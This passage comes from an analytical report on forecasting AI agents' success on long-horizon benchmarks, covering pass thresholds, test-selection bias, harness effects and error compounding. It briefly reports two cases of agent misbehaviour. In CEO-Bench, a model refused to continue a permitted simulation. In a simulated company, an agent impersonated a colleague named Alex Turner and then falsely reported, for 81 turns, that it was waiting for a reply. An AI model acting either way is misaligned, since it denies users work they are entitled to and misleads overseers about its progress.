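An agent that completes 19 of 20 equally weighted subtasks gets R = 0.95. It passes if the threshold is 0.95 but fails if passing requires a perfect score.

| Agent | Mean reward | Tasks with R of at least 0.95 | Tasks with R = 1 |
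|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, July | 0.51 | 28.3 percent | 19.6 percent |
| Average of 17 models, July | — | 6.4 percent | 3.2 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 0.69 | 48.1 percent | 42.9 percent |

Grok 4.5 had a mean reward just above one half but solved only 13 of 46 tasks. Those 13 contributed a little over half of its total reward, and the other 33 averaged about 0.32. In July, ten of the 17 models had no perfect scores. Li and colleagues also found 90 near misses, with rewards between 0.75 and 0.95, and only 50 passes. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks at the 0.95 threshold, though its highest reward was 0.94.

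Near misses matter for forecasting because a small improvement can turn many of them into passes at once. That may not happen if the last few percent of a task includes the hardest check. Li and colleagues, for example, put most of the reward on hidden test cases that are harder than the visible ones.

Scores on other tests also depend heavily on what counts as success. On SlopCodeBench, which asks agents to keep extending a program as its requirements change, Snorkel AI lists Astra as passing 16, 32 or 69 percent of checkpoints, depending on which of three pass conditions applies. In *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs but completed only 40 percent of tasks three times out of three. If every task were equally hard for Sol, that second figure would be about 23 percent. The difference suggests that Sol solves some tasks reliably and others rarely.

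### Low scores from older models

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on tasks with hidden rules. In one environment, the agent has 200 steps to switch on every light in a network where one switch can affect several lights. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 44 percent of runs. Xu and colleagues present this as the highest success rate overall, but it applies only to the lights environment. The same model succeeded in 66 percent of runs in another environment, where the agent has to install conflicting software packages. In a third, it ran a power grid successfully only 30 percent of the time, but people managed only 25 percent, so a score below half there doesn't show that agents trail people.

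The main difficulty was finding the rules. The leading models solved nearly every puzzle when Xu and colleagues told them how the lights worked. In 38 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, the agent had settled on a poor strategy without testing enough alternatives. Poor planning contributed to only two of those failures.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciCrafter, a set of 25 circuit-building tasks in the game Minecraft. The agent has to make lamps light up together or in a given sequence, and it can test its circuit 50 times. Small circuits work with simple wiring, but the game's electrical signal dies out after 15 blocks, so larger ones need components that renew it. These also delay the signal, which can put the lamps out of step. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 26 percent over eight runs of each task. GPT-5.2 scored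 25.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21 percent.

Hints about what to investigate, without the answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate to 52.5 percent. Adding a helper agent that ran controlled experiments raised it to 64 percent. Even with this help, no model completed a task at the hardest of the five levels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that leading models often failed to recognise what they didn't know. A newer model that asked better questions unprompted could score well above 26 percent, even if it were no better at building.

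Neither test has a published result from an autumn 2026 model. Given how rapidly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, the scores of 26 and 44 percent may be out of date and are better read as rough lower bounds on what current agents can do.

### When most models fail but the best one passes

In YC-Bench, an agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, choosing contracts and assigning staff. It starts with $200,000 and sees only the last 20 turns and its own notes. About a third of the clients secretly inflate the work after the agent accepts a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in April, and seven finished with less money on average than they started with.

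Yet Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each made a profit in all three runs. If a pass means making a profit, the best agents already succeeded more often than not, as far as three runs each can show. If it means finishing with $1 million, Opus 4.6 passed at most twice, because one run ended at $750,000. Bankruptcy was less common than the averages suggest. He and colleagues list 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs in the paper's table, but ten on the project's website.

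In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a longer simulation, an agent starts with $1 million and runs a software company for 500 days. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, only three of 14 models finished above $1 million even in their best run. A fixed set of rules that used no language model beat the other 11. GPT-5.5 ended its best run with $21.3 million but went bankrupt in the other two. Only Claude Fable 5 made a profit more than once, and its remaining run ended early because the model refused to continue. Two profitable runs out of three is a majority, but all three used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do in a different market.

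### How selection among tests distorts the trend

Designers usually want a new test to be hard for current models. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly while adjusting the difficulty of their tasks, and kept 46 of 120 candidates. Scores at launch on such tests understate how well agents do on long tasks in general. They can also make later progress look too fast, because designers aim for tasks just beyond current models, the ones the next models are most likely to solve.

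Luck adds to this effect if designers select tasks based on only a few runs. Suppose a model solves half of 100 candidate tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. It tries each task once, and the designers keep those it fails, which will be about 45 hard tasks and five easy ones. If the model tries these again, it will solve about 18 percent of them, up from zero, even though it hasn't improved. Repeated runs, like those for the terminal benchmark, reduce this error.

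Testers also lose interest in tests that agents can solve. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues argue that completing a game stops being a useful measure once all the leading models can do it, so they measure speed instead. Three models reached the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. The fastest, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames, while the human record is about 40,435. SpeedrunBench has no success rate, but if success meant finishing within twice the record time, all three models would have failed.

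Dropping solved tests from leaderboards makes agents' progress look slower than it is. Suppose researchers publish two tests every month, one fast and one slow. Agents' success rate passes 50 percent after three months on the fast test and after 18 on the slow one, and researchers then drop the test. At any time, about three fast tests and 18 slow ones will be in use. Slow tests make up half of all tests but 86 percent of those on current leaderboards. A forecaster who looks only at current leaderboards will therefore underestimate both how well agents do and how quickly they typically pass 50 percent.

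Uneven attention biases forecasts in the opposite direction. A jump from near zero to 60 percent makes news and prompts other people to test the next model, while a rise from 20 to 24 percent may go unreported. ARC-AGI-3 and the easiest Slay the Spire setting are prominent partly because scores on them rose fast. A trend based on well-known cases like these will be too steep, and its predicted crossing dates will be too early. These biases don't cancel out predictably, because their sizes depend on how the forecaster found the tests.

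### Choosing tests before seeing the outcome

A forecaster can avoid much of this bias by fixing the set of tests in advance. They could, for example, take every long-horizon test published between January and March 2026 that has a yes-or-no pass condition and typically needs at least 100 steps. If there are too many, choosing at random is safer than picking the interesting ones. The forecaster should write down each test's pass condition, harness and closing date before looking up any later scores. Tests that an agent already passed half the time at launch should stay in the set and count as early crossings, since dropping them would make progress look slower.

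The original version of a test should remain in the set even if its designers publish a new one. Otherwise a change in the mix of tasks, like the one in the terminal benchmark, will look like progress.

Tests that researchers haven't rerun on newer models need their own category. Suppose the set has 20 tests, all with success rates below 50 percent at launch. By the closing date, researchers have tested newer models on 12 of them, and success rates on seven have risen above 50 percent. Those seven are 58 percent of the retested tests, but the share of the whole set could be anywhere from 35 percent, if none of the other eight would have crossed the threshold, to 75 percent, if all of them would have. The forecaster would learn more from retesting two or three of those eight, chosen at random, than from another result on a famous game.

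## Separating the model's gains from the harness's

A score on a long game depends on both the model and the harness, and both have often changed between two published results. To find out how much each contributed, a tester has to run one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness, all on the same tasks.

For ARC-AGI-3, *Schema* comes closest to separating the model's gains from the harness's. It tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on the 25 public games. Each model played in ARC Prize's basic harness, in its developer's coding agent (Claude Code or Codex, which can keep notes and run programs) and in a new harness, also called Schema.

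| Model | Coding agent | Schema | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 percent | 86.1 percent | 40.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 percent | 99.2 percent | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra-high effort) | 57.4 percent | 91.8 percent | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | 62.3 percent | 96.7 percent | 34.4 |

Scores in the basic harness ranged from 1.2 to 20.2 percent. Moving a model from that harness to Schema added at least 66 points, while scores within any one harness differed by at most 19 points.

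The choice of model matters a great deal over longer periods, though it made little difference among these three, which came out within six weeks of one another. In ARC Prize's official harness, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 0.18 percent on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.16 percent. The only change to the harness between the two tests was its prompt.

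The harness can also determine whether a model achieves majority success. If a pass means finishing a game, no model passed more than six of the 25 games in the basic harness. Fable 5 and Sol at max effort passed 14 and 15 respectively in their coding agents, and both passed all 25 in Schema.

### How Schema raises scores

In Schema, the model writes a program that predicts how the screen will change after each move. The harness runs the program against every move recorded so far and lists the wrong predictions so the model can correct the program. The model can then use the program to search for a route without using moves in the real game. When the model commits to a plan, the harness carries it out one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

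The last step prevents a common waste of moves. In the game ls20, refuelling stations work only once. Without the automatic stop, an agent that believed they were reusable carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

The researchers also removed Schema's components one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most moves. The full harness scored 72.9 percent. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8 percent, and removing the automatic stop lowered it to 52.4 percent. Removing either the check against past moves or the search tools lowered the score by 11 to 14 points. Each of the ten games can change the score by up to ten points, so these results are better evidence that the components help than of how they rank.

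### OpenAI's two settings

Much smaller changes to a harness can also have a large effect. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

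OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI reports only a combined score for both changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Both scores are for the public games, and 38.3 is about 2.9 times 13.3, which is why OpenAI says the score "tripled". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3 with Sol's official 7.8 percent, which makes the gain look almost fivefold, and with Opus 5's 30.2. Both of those scores are for the semi-private games, so neither comparison uses the same tasks.

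The public games seem to be easier for some models. Sol scored 13.3 percent on them and 7.8 percent on the semi-private games in the official harness, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 2.3 and 0.8 percent. According to *Schema*, ARC Prize's figure of about 20 percent for Fable-class models is also a public score, so it is consistent with Sol's 7.8 percent being the semi-private record before Opus 5.

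OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Sol scored lower than that even with both settings on.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The Provider Adapter harness uses much the same two settings, while the Standard harness keeps only the model's notes. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses. The last column shows how much of the gap between the Standard score and 100 percent the Provider Adapter closed.

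| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 percent | $26,098 | 98.6 percent | $17,332 | 96 percent |
| extra-high | 59.3 percent | $37,317 | 98.4 percent | $18,147 | 96 percent |
| high | 54.8 percent | $40,705 | 99.9 percent | $18,817 | nearly 100 percent |
| medium | 38.6 percent | $48,090 | 98.4 percent | $19,285 | 97 percent |

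The two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort levels. At max effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At medium effort, it added 60 points and cut the cost by 60 percent. The gain in points was larger at medium effort because the Standard score was lower there, and the harness brought scores close to perfect at every level.

For Sol, similar settings closed only 29 percent of the gap. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, but the difference is large. Astra seems to have made much better use of its retained reasoning, so how much a harness helps depends on the model.

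We can't divide a joint gain exactly between the model and the harness, because the split depends on which we change first. At max effort, the rise from Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness to Astra's 98.6 percent in the Provider Adapter is 91 points. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 55 points and the harness for 36. If we change the harness first, and assume that Sol would gain the same 25 points on the semi-private games as on the public ones, the harness accounts for 25 points and the model for 66. On either calculation, the model contributed more than half of the rise.

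### NVIDIA's AVO system

NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its AVO system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) is a coding agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. It stores what it learns in a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when progress stalls.

The 30 percent is ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the semi-private games at high effort, while AVO played the public games at a different effort level. NVIDIA makes the headline claim but warns in the same post that the two figures don't measure what AVO contributed.

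VISTA, the visual harness, is a closer comparison because it used the same model on the same games. Both systems finished all 183 levels, but AVO took 6,624 moves, about 12 percent fewer than VISTA's 7,542. So AVO was more efficient but not necessary for finishing the games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also has a claimed score of 99.95 percent with Opus 5, in a harness based on PRO-LONG's searchable log. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the public games are little help in judging which harness is better.

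Opus 5 may also have been exposed to the games in training. *Schema* lists Opus 5's training data as ending in May 2026, two months after the public games came out. The training data for the three models in *Schema*'s own comparison ends in January or February, so prior exposure is less of a concern for those results.

### Whether harnesses work on unseen games

Before launch, ARC Prize tested whether harnesses would work on games their builders hadn't seen. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers couldn't access at the time. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87, up from zero without it. On bp35, it scored zero with and without the harness.

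The game tr87 isn't one of the three the researchers worked with, although The Decoder and ARC Prize both describe this result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. Unless the researchers had seen tr87 in another form, which the word "variant" leaves possible, both games were new to them. If both were new, the result shows that a harness can transfer well to one unseen game and fail completely on another. We can't tell from two games picked to illustrate a contrast which outcome is more common.

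Some evidence suggests that a general method can transfer to other kinds of game. The Schema researchers also tried their harness with Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In the basic harness, Astra won 11, 16 and 19 of the 21 public games at medium, high and max effort. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and 21. However, these games were also public, so the designers could have seen them.

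DemoEvolve used human demonstrations to improve a harness for Slay the Spire 2, then tested it on held-out random seeds. The average floor reached at the lowest difficulty rose from 18.17 to 28.83, according to *AlphaDefect* (2026). So the improvement carried over to new maps and cards in the same game, though the average floor doesn't show how many more runs the agent won.

### AgenticSTS and its memory layers

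The AgenticSTS harness for Slay the Spire 2, which rebuilds its prompt for every decision, lets a tester switch parts of its memory on and off. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, describe the five layers that make up each prompt:

1. fixed instructions
2. the legal actions and reply format for the current situation
3. the rules for relevant cards, relics and enemies
4. summaries of earlier games
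5. strategic guides that apply in particular situations

The model never receives a transcript of its earlier decisions, so the prompt stays at around 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts. The harness also calls the main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only for strategic choices, a median of 67 times a run. Fixed code or a faster model handles roughly 500 smaller decisions.

The main experiment had five conditions with ten games each, all at the lowest difficulty and with the same character, the Silent.

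| Condition | Wins | Mean progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no summaries or guides | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or guides | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, hand-written guides | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, guides filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, hand-written guides and summaries | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The widely reported rise from three wins to six combines a change of prompt with the addition of guides. When only the guides are added, the rise is from four wins to six. Even if the guides had no effect, a gap of at least two wins would appear in about two thirds of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). Cheng and colleagues would need about 97 games in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise in the win rate from 40 to 60 percent. Adding summaries of earlier games did not change the number of wins.

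They also kept the harness fixed and changed the model. Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each played five games with the guides and summaries and five without, and lost them all. With the full harness, the two models together won none of their ten games while Gemini won six of ten, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But the guides and summaries came from Gemini's own games, which may have favoured it. Adding them raised Qwen's average progress score from 14.6 to 26.9 and lowered DeepSeek's from 41.3 to 33.8. Without them, the two models won none of ten games and Gemini won three of ten, which is inconclusive.

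Cheng and colleagues then ran two other open-source agents, STS2MCP and CharTyr, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each lost all five of its games. Both keep adding to one long conversation, which in one run grew to about 500,000 tokens per call. But the agents also differed in reasoning settings and in how many moves they made per call, and CharTyr lost partly because it kept sending invalid actions. The results suggest that the choice of harness matters a lot for this model, but not that the long conversation caused the losses.

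### The dispute over fair harnesses

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to show how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. A harness written for ARC-AGI-3 can contain the strategy that the model is supposed to find, and then the score partly measures the designer's intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compares a model to a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing and no tools. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet argues that if ordinary people can solve the games this way, a truly general AI should be able to too.

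OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, because the tester always has to choose settings. It trains its models to reason with their earlier thoughts still available and sells them that way, so it considers a test with the same settings more informative. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this position, since it recommends that developers use its newer programming interface.

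OpenAI's argument strongly supports letting a model retain its reasoning between moves. People in ARC Prize's testing centre could remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a model that loses its reasoning has a handicap that they didn't. The argument is weaker as a defence of harnesses such as Schema, which add planning and checking tools that human players didn't have.

Chollet accepted much of this in a response reported by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that models would then run under different settings, and considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

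Using one interface for every model doesn't guarantee fairness either. The Decoder suggests that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

Chollet's rule is hard to apply to systems like AVO. NVIDIA built the agent for another purpose, but based parts of its connection to the games on VISTA, which others had designed for this kind of interactive game. Anyone writing a forecast question that excludes "custom" harnesses would need to specify whether AVO counts as custom.

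### Keeping harnesses apart in a forecast

A forecaster should first group scores by class of harness. The last column of this table lists the earliest-released model to score above 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the tests described above.

| Class | What the harness provides | Example | Earliest model above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | the game and the model's own notes | Standard | GPT-6 Astra, September (semi-private games) |
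| Developer's memory settings | retained reasoning and compaction | Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra, September (semi-private games) |
| General coding agent | files and the ability to run programs | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5, June (public games) |
| Specialised harness | tools or advice for a game or type of game | Schema | Claude Opus 4.8, May (public games) |

Scores from different classes or on different sets of tasks belong in separate series. When a tester changes the harness, the forecaster should start a new series, even if the test keeps its name. Joining Sol's 7.8 percent in July to Astra's 99.9 percent in September gives a rise of 92 points in eight weeks, but the rise in the notes-only series was 55 points.

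Running a model in both harnesses can show how large the break is, but one such model isn't enough to convert old scores into new ones. Retained reasoning and compaction closed 29 percent of the gap for Sol and at least 96 percent for Astra, so adding a fixed number of points to every older score would be badly wrong.

If a question allows any harness, the forecaster should check whether anyone has tried the best current model with the best existing harness. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent in ARC Prize's official test and 86.1 percent on the public games with the Schema harness, so a score can cross 50 percent without a new model.

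If the question names a harness, scores from more elaborate ones may still be an early hint of what models will later score on the named one. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into models, as happened when step-by-step reasoning went from a prompting technique to a feature of OpenAI's o1. But these scores are little help in predicting when that will happen, so they shouldn't be included in the trend for the named harness. The question should also state what happens if the tester retires that harness before the deadline, because ARC Prize has already changed its official set-up twice in six months.

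## Identifying what has improved in the models

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8 percent in July 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. The harness hardly changed, so most of the rise must come from the models. Developers publish little about how they achieve these gains. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which together cover most of model development.

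Outsiders therefore have to infer the causes from how agents play. Newer models may make fewer errors per step, understand an unfamiliar game better, learn more during a run, or have had more training on similar games. The cause matters for forecasting because a lower error rate should help on every long task, while training on puzzle games may help only with puzzle games.

### Small gains per step

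Suppose a game takes 1,000 steps and any mistake loses it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, wins with probability p^1000.

| Steps right | Games won |
|---|---|
| 99.2 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 99.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 99.8 percent | 13.5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.93 percent | about 50 percent |
| 99.95 percent | 61 percent |

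Halving an agent's error rate per step changes its success rate over a whole game to roughly the square root of what it was, so three halvings raise it from 1.8 to 61 percent. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score from 99.6 to 99.95 percent, which few people would notice.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead asked how long a task an agent can finish. An agent with step accuracy p completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. They then tested whether models behave this way on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

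All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, more than half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 68 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen.

Models that reason before answering did far better. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. Under the formula, those lengths imply step accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.81 percent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length.

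Compounding makes sudden jumps unsurprising, but it does not easily explain the largest ones. The best models of about April 2026 could barely win Slay the Spire at its lowest difficulty, and Astra won 98 percent of its runs in September. If the April models won 5 percent, the formula implies an average of three run-ending mistakes per game in April and 0.02 in September. Such mistakes would have become about 150 times rarer in five months, halving every three weeks. It seems more likely that the earlier models had a few recurring weaknesses that later models did not have, such as trouble operating the screen or a tendency to build bad decks. Counting how the April runs ended would help to check this guess.

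A general fall in the error rate should also have raised scores on other long tasks. On the 47 terminal tasks that didn't involve reconstructing a program, Astra solved 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, even though the two models were 55 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Forty-seven tasks are too few to rule out a modest general improvement, but Astra's gains were clearly uneven.

### Errors that agents repeat and errors they repair

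The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing earlier totals in each model's record of its own answers with wrong ones at a chosen rate, then measuring accuracy on turn 100. The models were less accurate when the record contained more errors.

The smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no mistakes, apparently because the text had grown long. This drop largely disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters, but past errors still lowered their accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

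Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because they worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones. Ignoring earlier turns is harmless when adding numbers, but an agent in a long game needs its earlier conclusions. The leading agents of 2026 all reason before acting, so the effect of earlier errors on accuracy probably explains little of their recent progress.

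An agent that gets better at repairing its mistakes can cross the 50 percent line without making fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 0.2 percent of its steps. If it repairs none of these mistakes, it wins 13.5 percent of its 1,000-step games. If it notices and repairs 65 percent of them in time, only 0.07 percent of its steps do lasting damage, and it wins about half of its games. If it repairs 90 percent, it wins 82 percent.

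Mistakes also come in clusters. At 99.8 percent accuracy, an agent makes an average of two mistakes in a 1,000-step game. If mistakes come in clusters of ten, a cluster occurs on average once in five games, and about 82 percent of games contain no mistakes. Average step accuracy therefore predicts the success rate poorly unless we also know how mistakes are spread across games.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes persist in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. It also describes a related case in which an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague, and reports for the remaining 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply.

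In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. The agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error. This is largely to be expected in this sample, because runs in which the agents recovered would usually have succeeded and been excluded. The study describes unrepaired errors but doesn't estimate how often agents repair their mistakes.

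The timing of the errors is more informative. In the median failed run, the fault that led to failure occurred 18 percent of the way through. If run-ending mistakes occurred at a constant rate and half of all runs succeeded, the median would be about 42 percent. A constant rate would produce a median of 18 percent only if about 98 percent of runs failed. Early faults suggest wrong plans and false beliefs more than an accumulation of slips. However, a language model annotated the runs and was told to find the earliest fault, which favours early answers. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of nine steps in the larger group.

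In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. The average progress score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document-processing tasks. A single error rate can't describe both kinds of work, because tasks that take people longer don't always take an agent more steps, and some steps are easier to get wrong or harder to undo than others.

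Khanal and colleagues also added a simple memory to each agent, but it did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks. So more information about the past doesn't automatically help an agent recover.

### Forming a correct model of the game

A player who misunderstands a game can carry out every step flawlessly and still lose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 recordings of the two models. Researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

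Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for, as when Opus 4.7 played the paint game cd82. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player has to match a key to a lock, as the arcade game Breakout. In other cases, the two models took the game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and used their moves to test rules it didn't have.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken belief about how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. Clicking did something else, but the level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

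The two models failed in different ways despite similar scores. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to one. In ar25, a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi. The comparison is weaker because the official runs didn't show GPT-5.5's reasoning. ARC Prize had to rerun it in a special mode that asked for explanations, which may have changed how it played.

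Later models wrote down rules much more precisely. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 was the first to translate the games into algebra, including equations for reflections. Astra invented its own shorthand. In one game, ARC Prize found the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded which screen coordinates operated each control, or where the player stood and what it was carrying.

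Astra's notes show that it understood these games, but not that the shorthand caused its success. ARC Prize chose the examples from a model that was doing well, and had changed its prompt since the May study to invite notes explicitly, so earlier models had less reason to write any. The Schema experiments are better evidence that precise notation helps, because Opus 4.8 did worse when prose notes replaced its program for predicting moves.

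Astra's action counts also suggest that understanding mattered more than careful execution. With the Provider Adapter, it used 52 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. ARC Prize found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. If execution errors were the main problem, we would expect agents to finish many levels inefficiently.

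Telling the agent the rules, as Xu and colleagues did with their puzzle about switching on lights, is a direct way to separate the two explanations. If the agent then succeeds, it had been failing to find the rules, as the leading models had in that puzzle, and if it still fails, it has a problem with planning or execution. Running this comparison on each new model would show whether models are improving at finding rules or at planning and execution, and would require only a second set of runs.

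### Learning from repeated play

An agent may also start badly and improve with practice. Epoch AI's learning score for Earthborne Rangers is the agent's result from the usual ten playthroughs minus its result from a series of two, in which it has to score as well as it can from the start. Both results use the better of two playthroughs, so the benefit of two chances roughly cancels out.

In July 2026, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more, according to Epoch AI. It also observed that more capable models took better notes.

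The gain of five is probably real, but the smaller gains are less certain. Epoch AI now runs each of its larger experiments five times. If the standard deviation between runs is three objectives, the standard error of a learning score is about 1.9, so gains of two or three could be partly luck. A gain of five would be hard to explain by luck, though it is the highest of several results, and the highest tends to be inflated by luck.

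A learning score also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that completes 19 of the 21 objectives without practice can gain at most two. As models get better at the first attempt, their learning scores may fall even if they learn just as well as before. Epoch AI's learning scores for people aren't directly comparable with those for models, because the baseline subtracted is the person's first two playthroughs in the same series, which the person knew wouldn't count.

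Whether a test allows practice matters most for a forecast. An agent that gained five objectives through practice would go from 8 to 13 of 21, past half of the available credit. But in a game the agent plays only once, such as a fresh NetHack dungeon, it can benefit only from what it learns before it dies.

### EdgeBench and its learning curve

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measures learning over much longer periods. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. They can test their work locally at any time, and can submit it to a separate judge that scores it on hidden cases and returns feedback. The software also scores the work at regular intervals without telling the agent. The published result at any point is the best score so far.

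Averaged over all the tasks, scores followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

Here t is the time since the run began, Smax is the level at which the score flattens out, tmid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and b sets the steepness. Each doubling of the time multiplies the odds S/(Smax − S) by 2^b. The scores of Claude Opus 4.8 show how it works. A curve with Smax = 55, tmid = 0.8 hours and b = 1 comes within half a point of all six published averages:

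| Hours | Measured score | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

Another 12 hours would add less than two points on this curve. Opus 4.8's average progress score passed 50 after a little over eight hours. Because that score averages progress over very different tasks, passing 50 doesn't mean the model succeeded more often than not.

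ByteDance propose a mechanism for the curve in which a task is a network of parts, and solving one part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because there are few solved parts to build on, and slows again at the end because few parts remain. The curve involves a logarithm because each increase in difficulty exposes many more parts to search.

The curve fits closely, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) of at least 0.997 for all five models. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs also predicted the rest to within about a point. But a close fit is less impressive than it looks, because a best-so-far score can only rise and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The data therefore support an S-shape but don't establish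 this formula or the proposed mechanism.

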